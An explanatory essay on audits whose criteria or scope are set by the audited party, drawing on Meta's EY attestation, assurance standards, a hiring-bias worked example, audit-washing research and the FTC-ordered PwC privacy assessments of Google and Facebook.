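# When the Audited Party Sets the Audit Standard

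## What is an audit standard, and which parts of it can the audited party set?

An audit is an examination in which someone compares an organisation's records, products or conduct with a standard and reports the result to people who rely on it. Companies hire auditors to check their accounts, factories, data security and, more recently, algorithms. The organisation under examination (the audited party) often supplies part of the standard. In May 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published an examination of its content-moderation figures by the accounting firm EY. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) shows that EY checked the figures for the last quarter of 2021 against "criteria specified within the management's assertion", a statement by Meta's own managers. An auditor in EY's position can truthfully report that the figures meet those criteria, but that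 doesn't establish whether they are the right figures for judging how well Meta moderates content.

An audit standard is the set of written rules on what a compliant audit must examine, which criteria it must apply and which methods it must use. The scope is the products, business units, time period and risks that the audit covers. The criteria are the benchmarks the auditor judges them against. The auditor's profession sets some of the rules, and no client can rewrite those. The rest are specific to each audit, and the client can have a large say in them.

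### What counts as an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates the target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. "Articulated expectations" are explicit statements of what the target ought to do. "Accountability" means that the result should inform a judgement with consequences for the target, so a purely theoretical paper on fairness doesn't qualify as an audit.

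Their definition requires fairly little independence. The assessors must work apart from the team that built the system, but they can work for the same company. The definition also doesn't specify what the criteria must contain. An evaluation counts as an audit whether the criteria are an exact numerical threshold or a page of vague principles, and no matter who chose them.

People who work with quality and safety standards sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with a stake examines it, as when a carmaker inspects a parts supplier. In a third-party audit, a separate organisation examines it, though the audited party often chooses and pays the auditor. Self-assessment is evaluation with no outside auditor, so a first-party audit is a self-assessment even if a separate in-house team does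 it.

"Internal" and "external" are used less consistently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the audited party, even if it is an outside firm, and external if it has no such contract. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adapts financial auditing to AI, allows a firm paid by the audited party to count as external if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. EY's work for Meta is a third-party audit in either case, but it is internal under the first definition and, if those safeguards apply, external under the second.

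### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call a job like EY's an assurance engagement. The international rules for engagements that don't concern historical financial accounts are in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013); the IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes standards for the accounting profession. There are always at least three parties: a responsible party, an auditor and the users of the report. In the Meta case the parts line up roughly like this:

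- The responsible party is Meta, which answers for the thing under examination.
- The auditor is EY.
- The users are Meta's management and board, to whom EY addressed its report, and in practice anyone who read it once Meta had put it online.
- The subject matter is what happened on the platforms that quarter: the posts that broke the rules and what Meta did about them.
- The criteria are the definitions and counting rules that turn those events into numbers.
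- The evidence is the data, documents and staff explanations that EY gathered.
- The opinion is EY's written conclusion.

Applying the criteria to the subject matter produces what the IAASB calls subject matter information, which here means the published figures. The auditor then concludes whether that information contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission big enough to influence users' decisions. A misstatement is defined as a departure from what the criteria would yield, so if the criteria leave something out, its absence from the figures isn't a misstatement.

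A management assertion is a statement by the audited party about its own practices, which the auditor then tests. For an audit of YouTube under the EU's Digital Services Act, Google's management asserted that YouTube had complied with the applicable requirements "in all material respects", apart from a list of exceptions. An attestation is an engagement in which the auditor gives an opinion on subject matter that someone else has already measured, often in the form of such an assertion. Usually the company chooses criteria, measures itself against them and signs the assertion, and the auditor then collects evidence and gives an opinion. The IAASB observes that in many attestations the responsible party also does the measuring and hires the auditor, so one organisation has three roles.

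The alternative is a direct engagement, in which the auditor does the measuring. US rules once normally expected an assertion, but CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported a new "direct examination" that needs none, introduced partly because many organisations lack the expertise to measure complex new subjects themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* makes a similar distinction for algorithms. Auditors can test the model themselves, which guards better against rubber-stamping, or check the evidence from the company's own tests, which is more efficient at scale. Even when the auditor tests directly, the audited party may still have chosen the criteria.

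Opinions also offer one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive conclusion, for example that the figures accord with the criteria in all material respects. The CAQ (2022), a US body that represents audit firms, calls this "a high but not absolute level of assurance". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk of being wrong, and states a negative conclusion, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the information is materially misstated. An agreed-upon procedures engagement ranks below both, because the auditor only carries out a list of specified steps and reports the findings, with no overall opinion. The CAQ notes that parties to a contract may settle for agreed-upon procedures even where the contract uses the word "audit".

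Reasonable assurance gives a reader more confidence than limited assurance that the figures follow the company's definitions, but no more reason to think that those definitions are good.

### When are criteria suitable?

The accounting profession saw this problem long ago, and its answer is a test of "suitable criteria". Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may take on an assurance engagement only after determining that the criteria have five characteristics:

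- Relevance: the resulting information helps the users make decisions.
- Completeness: the information doesn't omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors, in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the users can understand it.

The users must also be able to find out what the criteria are. On paper, the auditor has serious powers when criteria fail these requirements. If nobody can fix them, the auditor must turn down the engagement unless the law compels it. An auditor who discovers the failure later must consider withdrawing, or else qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one.

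The older US text, *Attest Engagements* from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lists four attributes: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. A newer set of standards, SSAE 18, replaced it for reports dated from May 2017. The Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016) names ISAE 3000 as the foundation of SSAE 18's core sections. According to a letter from GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, SSAE 18, as amended, was still in force in 2026, and a further revision out for comment would take effect in June 2029 at the earliest. The older text remains useful because it states explicitly who chooses.

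When the audited party supplies the criteria, the main difference is that the auditor cannot presume they are suitable and has to test them against the list. The IAASB allows that presumption for "established" criteria, which come from law or from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. Criteria from expert bodies must also meet the users' needs. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which auditors apply to the security and privacy of computer systems, have an even stronger status. They count as suitable by definition because they come from a committee that the AICPA has designated. EY used both outside criteria and the company's own in its engagement with Meta, judging Meta's internal controls against a widely used outside framework and the figures themselves against the criteria in Meta's assertion.

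So a company may write its own criteria, as long as they are suitable. Under the AICPA text, the responsible party or the client selects the criteria, whoever wrote them, and the client is responsible for deciding that they are appropriate "for its purposes". *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, a guide by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes the same division of responsibility under SSAE 18. The AICPA also accepts that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. In its example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolves every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale.

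These two criteria can give very different results. Suppose a shop has 10,000 new customers. Fifty complain, the shop satisfies all fifty, and 9,000 of the others never come back. The shop's record is perfect if measured by complaints but dismal if measured by repeat purchases. The AICPA offers the complaints criterion as an example of a legitimate choice, and the shop makes that choice. A strict auditor might still object that the criterion is incomplete, since most unhappy customers leave without complaining.

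ISAE 3000 also has weaknesses. Criteria that a company designs for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the users, which is a real constraint. But the IAASB calls it "desirable" for the intended users *or the engaging party* to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. The engaging party is whoever hired the auditor, often the audited party, so a company can end up confirming on the users' behalf that its own criteria suit them. The IAASB also tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria, and says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped select them. An auditor can still proceed if they didn't.

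In a government audit, the audited body may be asked to agree to the criteria without having to supply them. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Audit Criteria* has the same five characteristics, but the Office's auditors seek written acknowledgement from the audited body that the criteria are suitable.

Established criteria for auditing algorithms have been scarce. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, found few specific rules or standards outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation. The regulators concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. In 2025 the NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants, was still relaying a call for the profession to help develop criteria for AI. When no suitable established criteria exist, the parties can develop some for the engagement.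 ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises the auditor to consider consulting the responsible party and, where appropriate, the users. The audited party therefore has more room to shape the criteria when the subject is newer.

### What the audited party controls, and what independence can fix

An audited party may influence four parts of an audit: the scope, the criteria, the evidence, and the choice and payment of the auditor. Meta's case shows some influence over all four. The engagement covered one quarter and one set of published metrics, and the assertion contained the criteria for those metrics. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes giving EY full access to the necessary data and to dozens of employees, which is to Meta's credit, but Meta controlled that access. *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement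 Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020), a running post by a Meta programme manager, announced that the company had selected EY.

Most rules about auditors deal with the evidence and with the auditor's ties to the client. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* finds that legislation on AI audits has focused mostly on independence. Independence matters a great deal for honest reporting, but it does not check the criteria the auditor applies. The IAASB lists twelve matters that the profession's ethics code covers under independence, including loans, family ties, fees, gifts and threatened litigation, but not who wrote the criteria.

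In an audit opinion, the auditor states that information is sound when measured by certain criteria. Independence makes the auditor more likely to report this honestly. But readers usually want to know whether the company is doing well at the thing the audit was for, and they can conclude that from the opinion only if meeting the criteria amounts to doing well. If it doesn't, a more honest auditor makes the opinion more trustworthy, but readers still can't tell from it how well the company is doing.

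More careful measurement doesn't supply the premise either. Meta's *Assessment Scope* (2022) describes computing metrics at least twice, once with the company's measurement systems and once with separate validation scripts. This catches calculation errors, but if both calculations use the same definition, neither can show that the definition is poor. According to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), outside advisers who reviewed the reporting of the company, then called Facebook, asked among other things whether the published metrics were the most informative way to measure violations and the company's response. That question is about the criteria, and an attestation addresses it only to the extent that the suitability test does.

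Scope works in much the same way. The IAASB forbids an auditor to accept an assurance engagement if the client's limits on the work would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion. But an auditor can still reach a sound conclusion when the scope is narrow. In the IAASB's example, a company asks for a report on several programmes with good environmental results. The IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has "more significant programs with less favorable outcomes" that it isn't reporting. It says only that this "may be appropriate", so much depends on the auditor's willingness to challenge the client.

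Independence does help an auditor stand up to a client, because an auditor who can afford to lose the client is better placed to call its criteria misleading or refuse a flattering scope. But this ensures only a minimum standard. The auditor can reject criteria that fail the test, but cannot make the client choose the most searching of those that pass. Critics call the worst outcomes audit-washing, the use of an inadequate audit to give false assurance.

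### Three degrees of influence

An audited party can influence the standard most directly by writing it, as Meta did with the criteria for its metrics. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the criteria, and the only check is the auditor's test of whether they are suitable. Readers can at least see from the assertion whose criteria they are.

A company can also set the parts of a standard that a law or official order leaves open. The authority requires an audit and names a goal, such as "reasonable" protection of personal data, and the company decides what counts as meeting it. Facebook's privacy assessments under a US regulator's order are an example. Readers are easier to mislead in these cases, because the legal requirement can lead them to think the authority set the test when it may only have required one.

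A company can also belong to the group that writes the standard. In 2026 KPMG, another large accounting firm, announced that one of its AI agent systems had been certified against AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape standards for such agents. One member among 250 has far less control than a company that drafts its own criteria, and nothing in the announcement suggests that KPMG shaped the version it passed. But a member's influence is harder to trace. And if the group counts as a recognised expert body with a transparent process, its criteria become "established", so auditors may presume they are suitable, whereas they would have to test criteria written by a single company.

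## How can a self-chosen standard make a bad system pass?

However a company comes to influence a standard, it can use that influence in about six ways. None of them requires a dishonest auditor or a false number. Some don't require bad intentions either, since people tend to choose criteria they know how to measure and expect to meet.

### Six ways to pass

The simplest way is to leave the risky unit out of the audit. A bank with nine sound branches and one that takes cash from smugglers can commission an audit of the nine, and the auditor will truthfully report that they are sound. The IAASB's advice to think about what a client isn't reporting helps only if the auditor has reason to suspect the tenth branch.

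The company can instead keep everything in scope and choose a lenient metric or threshold. For example, a face-recognition vendor might require only 95% accuracy overall. If a group makes up a tenth of the test and the system gets one in five of its members wrong, the system can still pass by being correct for 97% of everyone else. A reader who sees only the overall accuracy can't tell that the errors fall disproportionately on that group.

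A company can also replace an outcome in its standard with a process, so that "users are protected" becomes "a policy exists". A messaging app can then pass because its board approves a child-safety policy every year, even while strangers continue to message children. Process criteria are popular for good reasons, since an auditor can check them from documents and two auditors will usually agree on the result. But a process may not protect users, and whether it does is much harder to check than whether a document exists.

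Vague verbs can also let a bad system pass. If a developer's standard requires it to "consider" testing its software on unusual cases, the developer can comply by discussing the tests at a meeting and deciding not to run them. "Address" and "take into account" work similarly. Such verbs appear in real standards, including one for the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA.

A company can also decide that the audit duty does not apply to it. Under New York City's law on hiring software, for example, an employer can conclude that its software plays too small a part in the decision to need a bias audit. Outsiders then don't have even a favorable report to examine.

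Finally, the company can change the standard when it expects to fail. If a delivery firm has promised to settle 90% of complaints within two days, and finds in November that it is settling only 70% in that time, it can extend the deadline to five days before the auditor's visit in January. The auditor then tests the new promise, and only readers who kept the old one will notice the change.

Managers can leave out the risky branch or move a target in time only if they have some idea of where the trouble is. They can use a vague verb without knowing this, because almost any system will satisfy one.

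### A hiring example

Hiring is an especially clear example of how scope and metric affect an audit, because US regulators have long used one simple number, the impact ratio. This is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive. The ratio is 67/90, or about 0.74, which is below the threshold.

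The 0.80 threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer that falls below it can still defend its procedure by showing that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The rule's legal standing is also shaky. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) shares with other federal agencies. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected that it would make a final decision to rescind its version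 in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying theirs. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

But people also use the four-fifths rule outside federal enforcement. Raghavan and Kim note that many computer scientists and practitioners who try to make models fair refer to it as a measure of legal compliance. So a company that wants a threshold for its own audit standard has an obvious one to borrow.

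A hypothetical employer uses one screening program for two jobs. Job A attracts 800 applicants and job B attracts 200, with equal numbers of men and women applying for each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 500 (48%) | 204 of 500 (40.8%) | 0.85 |

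The pooled audit passes, since 0.85 is above 0.80. Job B fails badly. To reach 0.80 there, the program would have to select 32 women instead of 24. This doesn't show in the pooled ratio because four-fifths of the applicants, and an even larger share of the people selected, belong to job A. If the program selected only 12 of the 100 women who applied for job B, that job's ratio would drop to 0.30, but the pooled ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the audit would still pass.

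A woman who applies for job B gets no benefit from the program's better record on job A. The federal guidelines cover the selection process for each job, so a federal investigator wouldn't have to accept the pooled figure. But an employer that borrows the 80% threshold for its own standard can omit the job-by-job requirement. An auditor can then check all 444 selections, find every one correctly recorded, and accurately report that the program meets the employer's standard.

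The choice of metric also matters. Suppose the employer had used a test of statistical significance, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the program treated men and women alike. For the pooled data, that would happen about 2% of the time. By the usual convention, anything under 5% counts as a significant difference, so the pooled data fail this test even though they pass on the impact ratio. Job A passes both tests, and job B fails both. Combining the three scopes with the two metrics gives six possible audits of the same program and applicants, of which three pass and three fail.

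### What a pass is worth when the company chooses

A small calculation helps show how much a reader should trust a pass if the company may have tried several audits and published the best. The numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

Suppose half of all systems are good and half are bad. A good system passes some criterion with probability 0.9, and a bad one passes with probability 0.2. Out of 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, 90 good and 20 bad will pass on average. A reader who knows only that a system passed can therefore be 90/110, or about 82%, confident that it is good.

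Now let the company try *n* criteria of this quality and publish only the best result. It has nothing to publish only if the system fails all *n*. If the chance of passing any one criterion is *p*, the chance of failing all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With five criteria, a bad system passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. A good system was already likely to pass, so the extra criteria raise its chance only a little.

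| Criteria tried | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 53% |

If the company can choose from ten criteria, a pass raises the reader's confidence only from 50% before the audit to 53%.

There's nothing wrong with any of the ten criteria. Each one passes nine in ten good systems and fails eight in ten bad ones, so an auditor who tested the published criterion for suitability could reasonably approve it. The damage comes from the nine results that nobody outside the company sees. If the company had to publish all its results, more criteria would help the reader instead. A system that passed all five of five criteria would be good with a probability of over 99.9%, while one that passed only one of the five would be good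 with a probability of about 0.1%. (Requiring all five passes would be harsh, since about 41% of good systems would miss at least one.)

The table gives the percentages a reader should believe after learning how many criteria the company tried. A reader who assumes the company tried only the published criterion will still believe 82%. If the company tried five, that reader will be wrong about passing systems much more often than expected.

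The calculation assumes that the company sees every result before it chooses and always publishes a pass if it has one. It also assumes that all the criteria are equally informative, and that companies with good and bad systems try the same number of them. In practice, companies with bad systems may try more. If companies with good systems publish their first result, while companies with bad systems try ten criteria, good systems pass 90% of the time and bad ones 89%, so a pass is almost no evidence that a system is good.

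Fixing the criterion in advance restores the 82%, even if the company chooses it, provided that the company can't predict the result. A deadline stops the company from choosing a criterion after seeing the audit results, but not from using what it already knows. A company that has tested its system privately for a year can commit to a criterion months before the audit and still have chosen it because it expected the system to pass.

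The calculation also assumes that the criteria are independent, meaning that among systems of the same quality, passing one criterion makes a system no more likely to pass another. Real criteria often overlap. If they overlapped completely, all ten results would always agree, the company would gain nothing by choosing among them, and the answer would be 82% again. Partial overlap gives a figure in between. For example, if all the results agree half the time and are independent the other half, the chance that a passing system is good is about 69% with five criteria and 63% with ten. The amount of overlap depends on the case, but in the hiring example two reasonable metrics disagreed about the same pooled data.

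### Why the practice persists

If readers can work this out, they should discount passes on self-chosen standards until companies stop seeking them. Three well-known accounts offer reasons why this doesn't happen, and each identifies a different main failure.

Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, attribute audit-washing to the lack of agreed standards. "Audit" can mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous outside review, so a company can commission an undemanding review and advertise it as an audit. They argue that a poor audit can be worse than none because it can deflect attention from harms or even excuse them. They propose settling who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it takes place and how the auditor reaches a conclusion.

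HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the audit's scope and the auditors' independence, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 would have required businesses to audit the algorithms they use for decisions about jobs, credit and housing. It would have let the businesses choose their own methods, which they would report to the city's attorney general.

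The longest case is Facebook's civil rights audit, and it fits the argument less well. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The audit followed no predetermined standard and covered only the United States, while Facebook's human rights record elsewhere was under heavy criticism. The auditors still described Facebook's decision to keep up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights", which is harsher than one might expect on the audit-washing account. Facebook then promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors were independent and critical. Their complaint is largely that nothing obliged the company to change, which is a serious fault but a different one from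 false assurance.

A Dutch case supports them better. The Netherlands Court of Audit, a public body, published its own framework for auditing government algorithms and applied it to nine of them, and six failed. The Court chose its cases partly because they carried a high risk of misuse, so this failure rate can't be compared with the pass rate of audits that companies commission. Still, it is what one would hope to see when the audited party has no say in the questions.

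The main difficulty for this account is that the cases mix several faults together. HireVue's audit had a disputed scope, doubts about independence and restricted publication, so it is unclear how much a common standard would have fixed. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental regulation and health, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make algorithms accountable without sustained attention to institutional design. Goodman and Tréhu themselves warn that companies can meet a fixed standard and do no more. They also suggest that self-audits might be good enough where the substantive legal standard is already clear, such as for disparate impact (unequal effects on different groups). That looks optimistic given the hiring example, because the four-fifths rule is about as clear as a threshold can be, yet an employer that may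 choose the pool of applicants can still get either a pass or a fail.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives less reason to hope that better standards would help. In a 1994 paper and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*, he argued that auditing had changed as it spread far beyond company accounts. An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital or read every loan file in a bank. It is much cheaper to check that the organisation has a system for doing its own checks, which Power called the control of control. Organisations respond by building systems that leave a trail, and auditors end up examining the trail. When something goes badly wrong, people usually demand more auditing of the same kind.

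On this view, audits come to check processes instead of outcomes even if nobody is trying to flatter the audited party, because processes are what auditors can feasibly check. The audited party gains influence almost by accident, because it designs the control system that the auditor examines. Power's evidence was historical and mostly British, and covered the growth of auditing in public services, universities, medicine, environmental management and quality certification during the 1980s and 1990s. Quality certification is probably the clearest case. A certificate of quality management shows that a firm has documented procedures and follows them, but a firm can do both and still consistently make a poor product.

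A defender of auditing can reply that good controls are evidence of good performance, and sometimes the best evidence. An auditor who checks 200 loans learns about last quarter's lending, while one who finds that the lender has a working check on every loan also has some reason for confidence about the next quarter. An auditor can also do both, as EY did when it examined Meta's internal controls and its published figures. To answer this, Power would need to show how often organisations with approved controls perform badly, which a history of how auditing spread doesn't show.

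Others have doubted the audit society thesis as a whole. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* rejects it in the title, but acknowledges its extraordinary success among social scientists and in serious journalism. Power's *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) looks back on the thesis, partly self-critically, and discusses how to develop it further. The thesis seems most useful for explaining why process criteria are so attractive, and weaker as a claim that audits in general have stopped measuring performance.

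Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how federal judges assess employers' evidence of compliance. US civil rights laws forbid discrimination at work but don't require employers to set up any particular policy or office. Employers respond by creating structures that signal compliance, such as antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. These spread between organisations, and employment lawyers tell clients that the structures offer protection in court. Judges, many of whom have led or represented large organisations, eventually come to see the structures as proof of compliance. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that ideas about what the law requires come partly from the organisations it governs.

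Something similar could happen with audit standards. If expert bodies base "established" criteria on what companies already do, a criterion that one company chose for its own convenience could be presumed suitable.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, 1,024 in all, and trained law students to record how judges treated 45 kinds of such structures. They counted a judge as deferring only if the opinion used a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Judges increasingly deferred to the structures as they became common. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices”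 Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to study who won.

Judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinised 0.42, so they did not really examine about half of the structures they relied on or assessed. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, even though those judges were otherwise more favourable to employees.

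In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee alleged that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's antiharassment policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and it gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the reporting problem but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

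In these statistics, deference may accompany employer victories without causing them. A judge who already thinks a claim is weak may mention the employer's policy in passing and see no need to examine it. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case, the employee's backing, the judge's politics and the year, but they had no direct measure of how strong the employee's evidence was. Cases like *Leopold* make it hard to believe that weak claims explain the whole pattern, but we can't tell from them how much is left unexplained. The sample also ends in 1999 and excludes the many disputes that never produced a judicial opinion.

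Some of these structures may work, in which case a judge who counts them as evidence isn't simply making a mistake. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book on the theory, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Krieger and colleagues give part of an answer, citing earlier research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly. That research found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, but that government compliance agreements setting binding goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minority managers.

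## What happened when Facebook and Google chose the criteria for their privacy assessments?

In 2011 and 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer privacy, settled with Google and Facebook, which it had accused of breaking privacy promises to their users. The resulting orders required each company to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years. Both hired the accounting firm PwC.

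*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) reprints the orders' central clause, which required each company to have a "comprehensive privacy program that is reasonably designed to" address privacy risks in its products and protect users' information. Each company's controls, meaning the policies and procedures that deal with those risks, had to be "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The clause doesn't list specific controls or set a measure of how much privacy is enough, so the companies had to supply both.

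FTC officials called the assessments audits and made them sound demanding. David Vladeck, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". James Kohm, of the enforcement division, predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said the FTC didn't want an auditor who would just "rubber stamp their procedures". In a 2012 letter to the campaign group Human Rights First, the FTC wrote that Facebook's auditor would have to certify that the company's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout the two years.

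Gray, a lawyer and a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the orders required a programme reasonably designed to "address" privacy risks, a verb so vague that almost any system can satisfy it. Arguably, they didn't require reasonable privacy protection. The FTC would also have had to prove in court that a company had fallen short of a "reasonable" standard that nobody agreed on. She argues that the assessments therefore mattered more than they would have under a clearer order.

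### Seven points and nine assertions

Google's assessments covered seven points, which Gray summarises roughly as follows:

1. Google has a written, comprehensive privacy programme.
2. Specific employees work on it.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and undertakes to reduce them.
4. It has procedures to address the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors whether the programme is effective.
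6. It has contracts with outside firms that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. It evaluates and adjusts the programme when its business changes.

All seven concern whether a process exists, so a company could meet them all while collecting far more data than its users realised. Gray says the assessor only had to find some evidence for each, such as a published privacy policy, privacy training for some employees, or a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

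In Google's defence, the FTC's later order against Facebook requires much the same things as Google's list: responsible employees, risk assessments, safeguards, testing, capable service providers and periodic adjustment. But Google's list lacks the next level of detail. Google could have found it in the "generally accepted privacy principles" published by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, which include many illustrative controls. The AICPA only recommended these principles, however, so an assessor could follow generally accepted procedures, as the orders required, without using them. Both companies used custom lists. Facebook told the FTC that it had taken the AICPA's principles as a benchmark, but Gray found no sign of this in the criteria PwC applied.

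Facebook's list was longer. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as "defined by nine assertions which are supported by 61 controls". Managers normally assert that their company meets some criteria, but Facebook's nine assertions were themselves the criteria. PwC's report, as Gray quotes it, stated that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria (assertions)". PwC tested the 61 controls, which were the procedures meant to make the assertions true.

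The orders did give PwC one opportunity to judge the criteria, because they required the assessor to explain how the controls suited the company's size, activities and data. According to Gray, PwC's explanation for Facebook repeated the order almost verbatim and then stated that management had developed the criteria on that basis. PwC therefore reported Facebook's view of the criteria instead of giving its own.

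### Where the circularity lies

PwC again gave Facebook a clean opinion for the two years to February 2017. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's finding that the controls were working well enough "to provide reasonable assurance to protect the privacy of covered information". PwC reached this conclusion "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", so its finding about the safety of people's information was limited to the programme that Facebook had described.

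Gray compares such opinions to an auditor certifying that a company has a reasonable privacy programme because management says so. This is a little unfair to PwC, which didn't simply take Facebook's word that the controls existed and worked. But she is right that "testing" can mean very little, because an auditor's "inquiry" test can consist of asking employees whether they do what management has asserted. The public versions of the reports don't show how often PwC went further.

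Even with rigorous testing, the benchmark would still have been circular. Facebook identified its privacy risks, wrote assertions about them and designed controls to support the assertions. PwC then checked the controls. Suppose a company has 21 serious privacy risks, notices 20 and builds a sound control for each of those. An assessor who tests all 20 controls will find that they work and will have no reason to look at the twenty-first risk, because it has no control. Gray observes that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something the company overlooked or didn't properly disclose, so the assessments were weakest on the problems the FTC most often handled.

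She also quotes a security expert on certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Because the company decides which risks to document and how to manage them, he compares it to an athlete who gets to "design their own high-jump bar", records its height and material, and then jumps over it. The certifier confirms that the jump took place. The expert didn't think this made certification worthless, but he wanted companies to publish their requirements and risk assessments so that outsiders could judge how demanding they were and how far to trust the company. With the Google and Facebook assessments, the public got the assessor's confirmation but only a heavily redacted description of what the companies were assessed against.

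### Did the assessments cover the companies Facebook bought?

In June 2015 the FTC wrote to Facebook about PwC's latest assessment, which covered the two years to February 2015. Facebook had made numerous acquisitions in that time, and the FTC wanted PwC to verify in detail whether and how Facebook had dealt with each one's effect on its privacy programme. The FTC evidently couldn't tell from the report how much of Facebook's business PwC had examined.

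PwC sent its answer to Facebook, on the grounds that Facebook was its client and had received the FTC's letter. PwC explained that Facebook sorted its acquisitions into staff, technology and companies that kept operating independently. New staff went through Facebook's usual background checks and training. The programme also covered technology that Facebook built into its own products. But "any independently operated affiliates were not included in PwC's assessment".

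Facebook justified this by saying that the order limited the required assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc. It also argued that the gap was smaller than it looked. It said the formal programme applied to any acquired technology, product or feature that it integrated into services for Facebook users. Even companies that stayed independent, it said, were subject to some of the controls PwC tested, such as security measures for anyone with access to Facebook's infrastructure.

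This reply is reasonable, but it means that Facebook's decision about how closely to integrate a company determined how much of it the assessor saw. Facebook bought WhatsApp, a messaging service with hundreds of millions of users, in 2014, well within the period. The FTC had asked about each acquisition, but the released letters don't name any acquired company, so the public can't learn from them how PwC treated WhatsApp.

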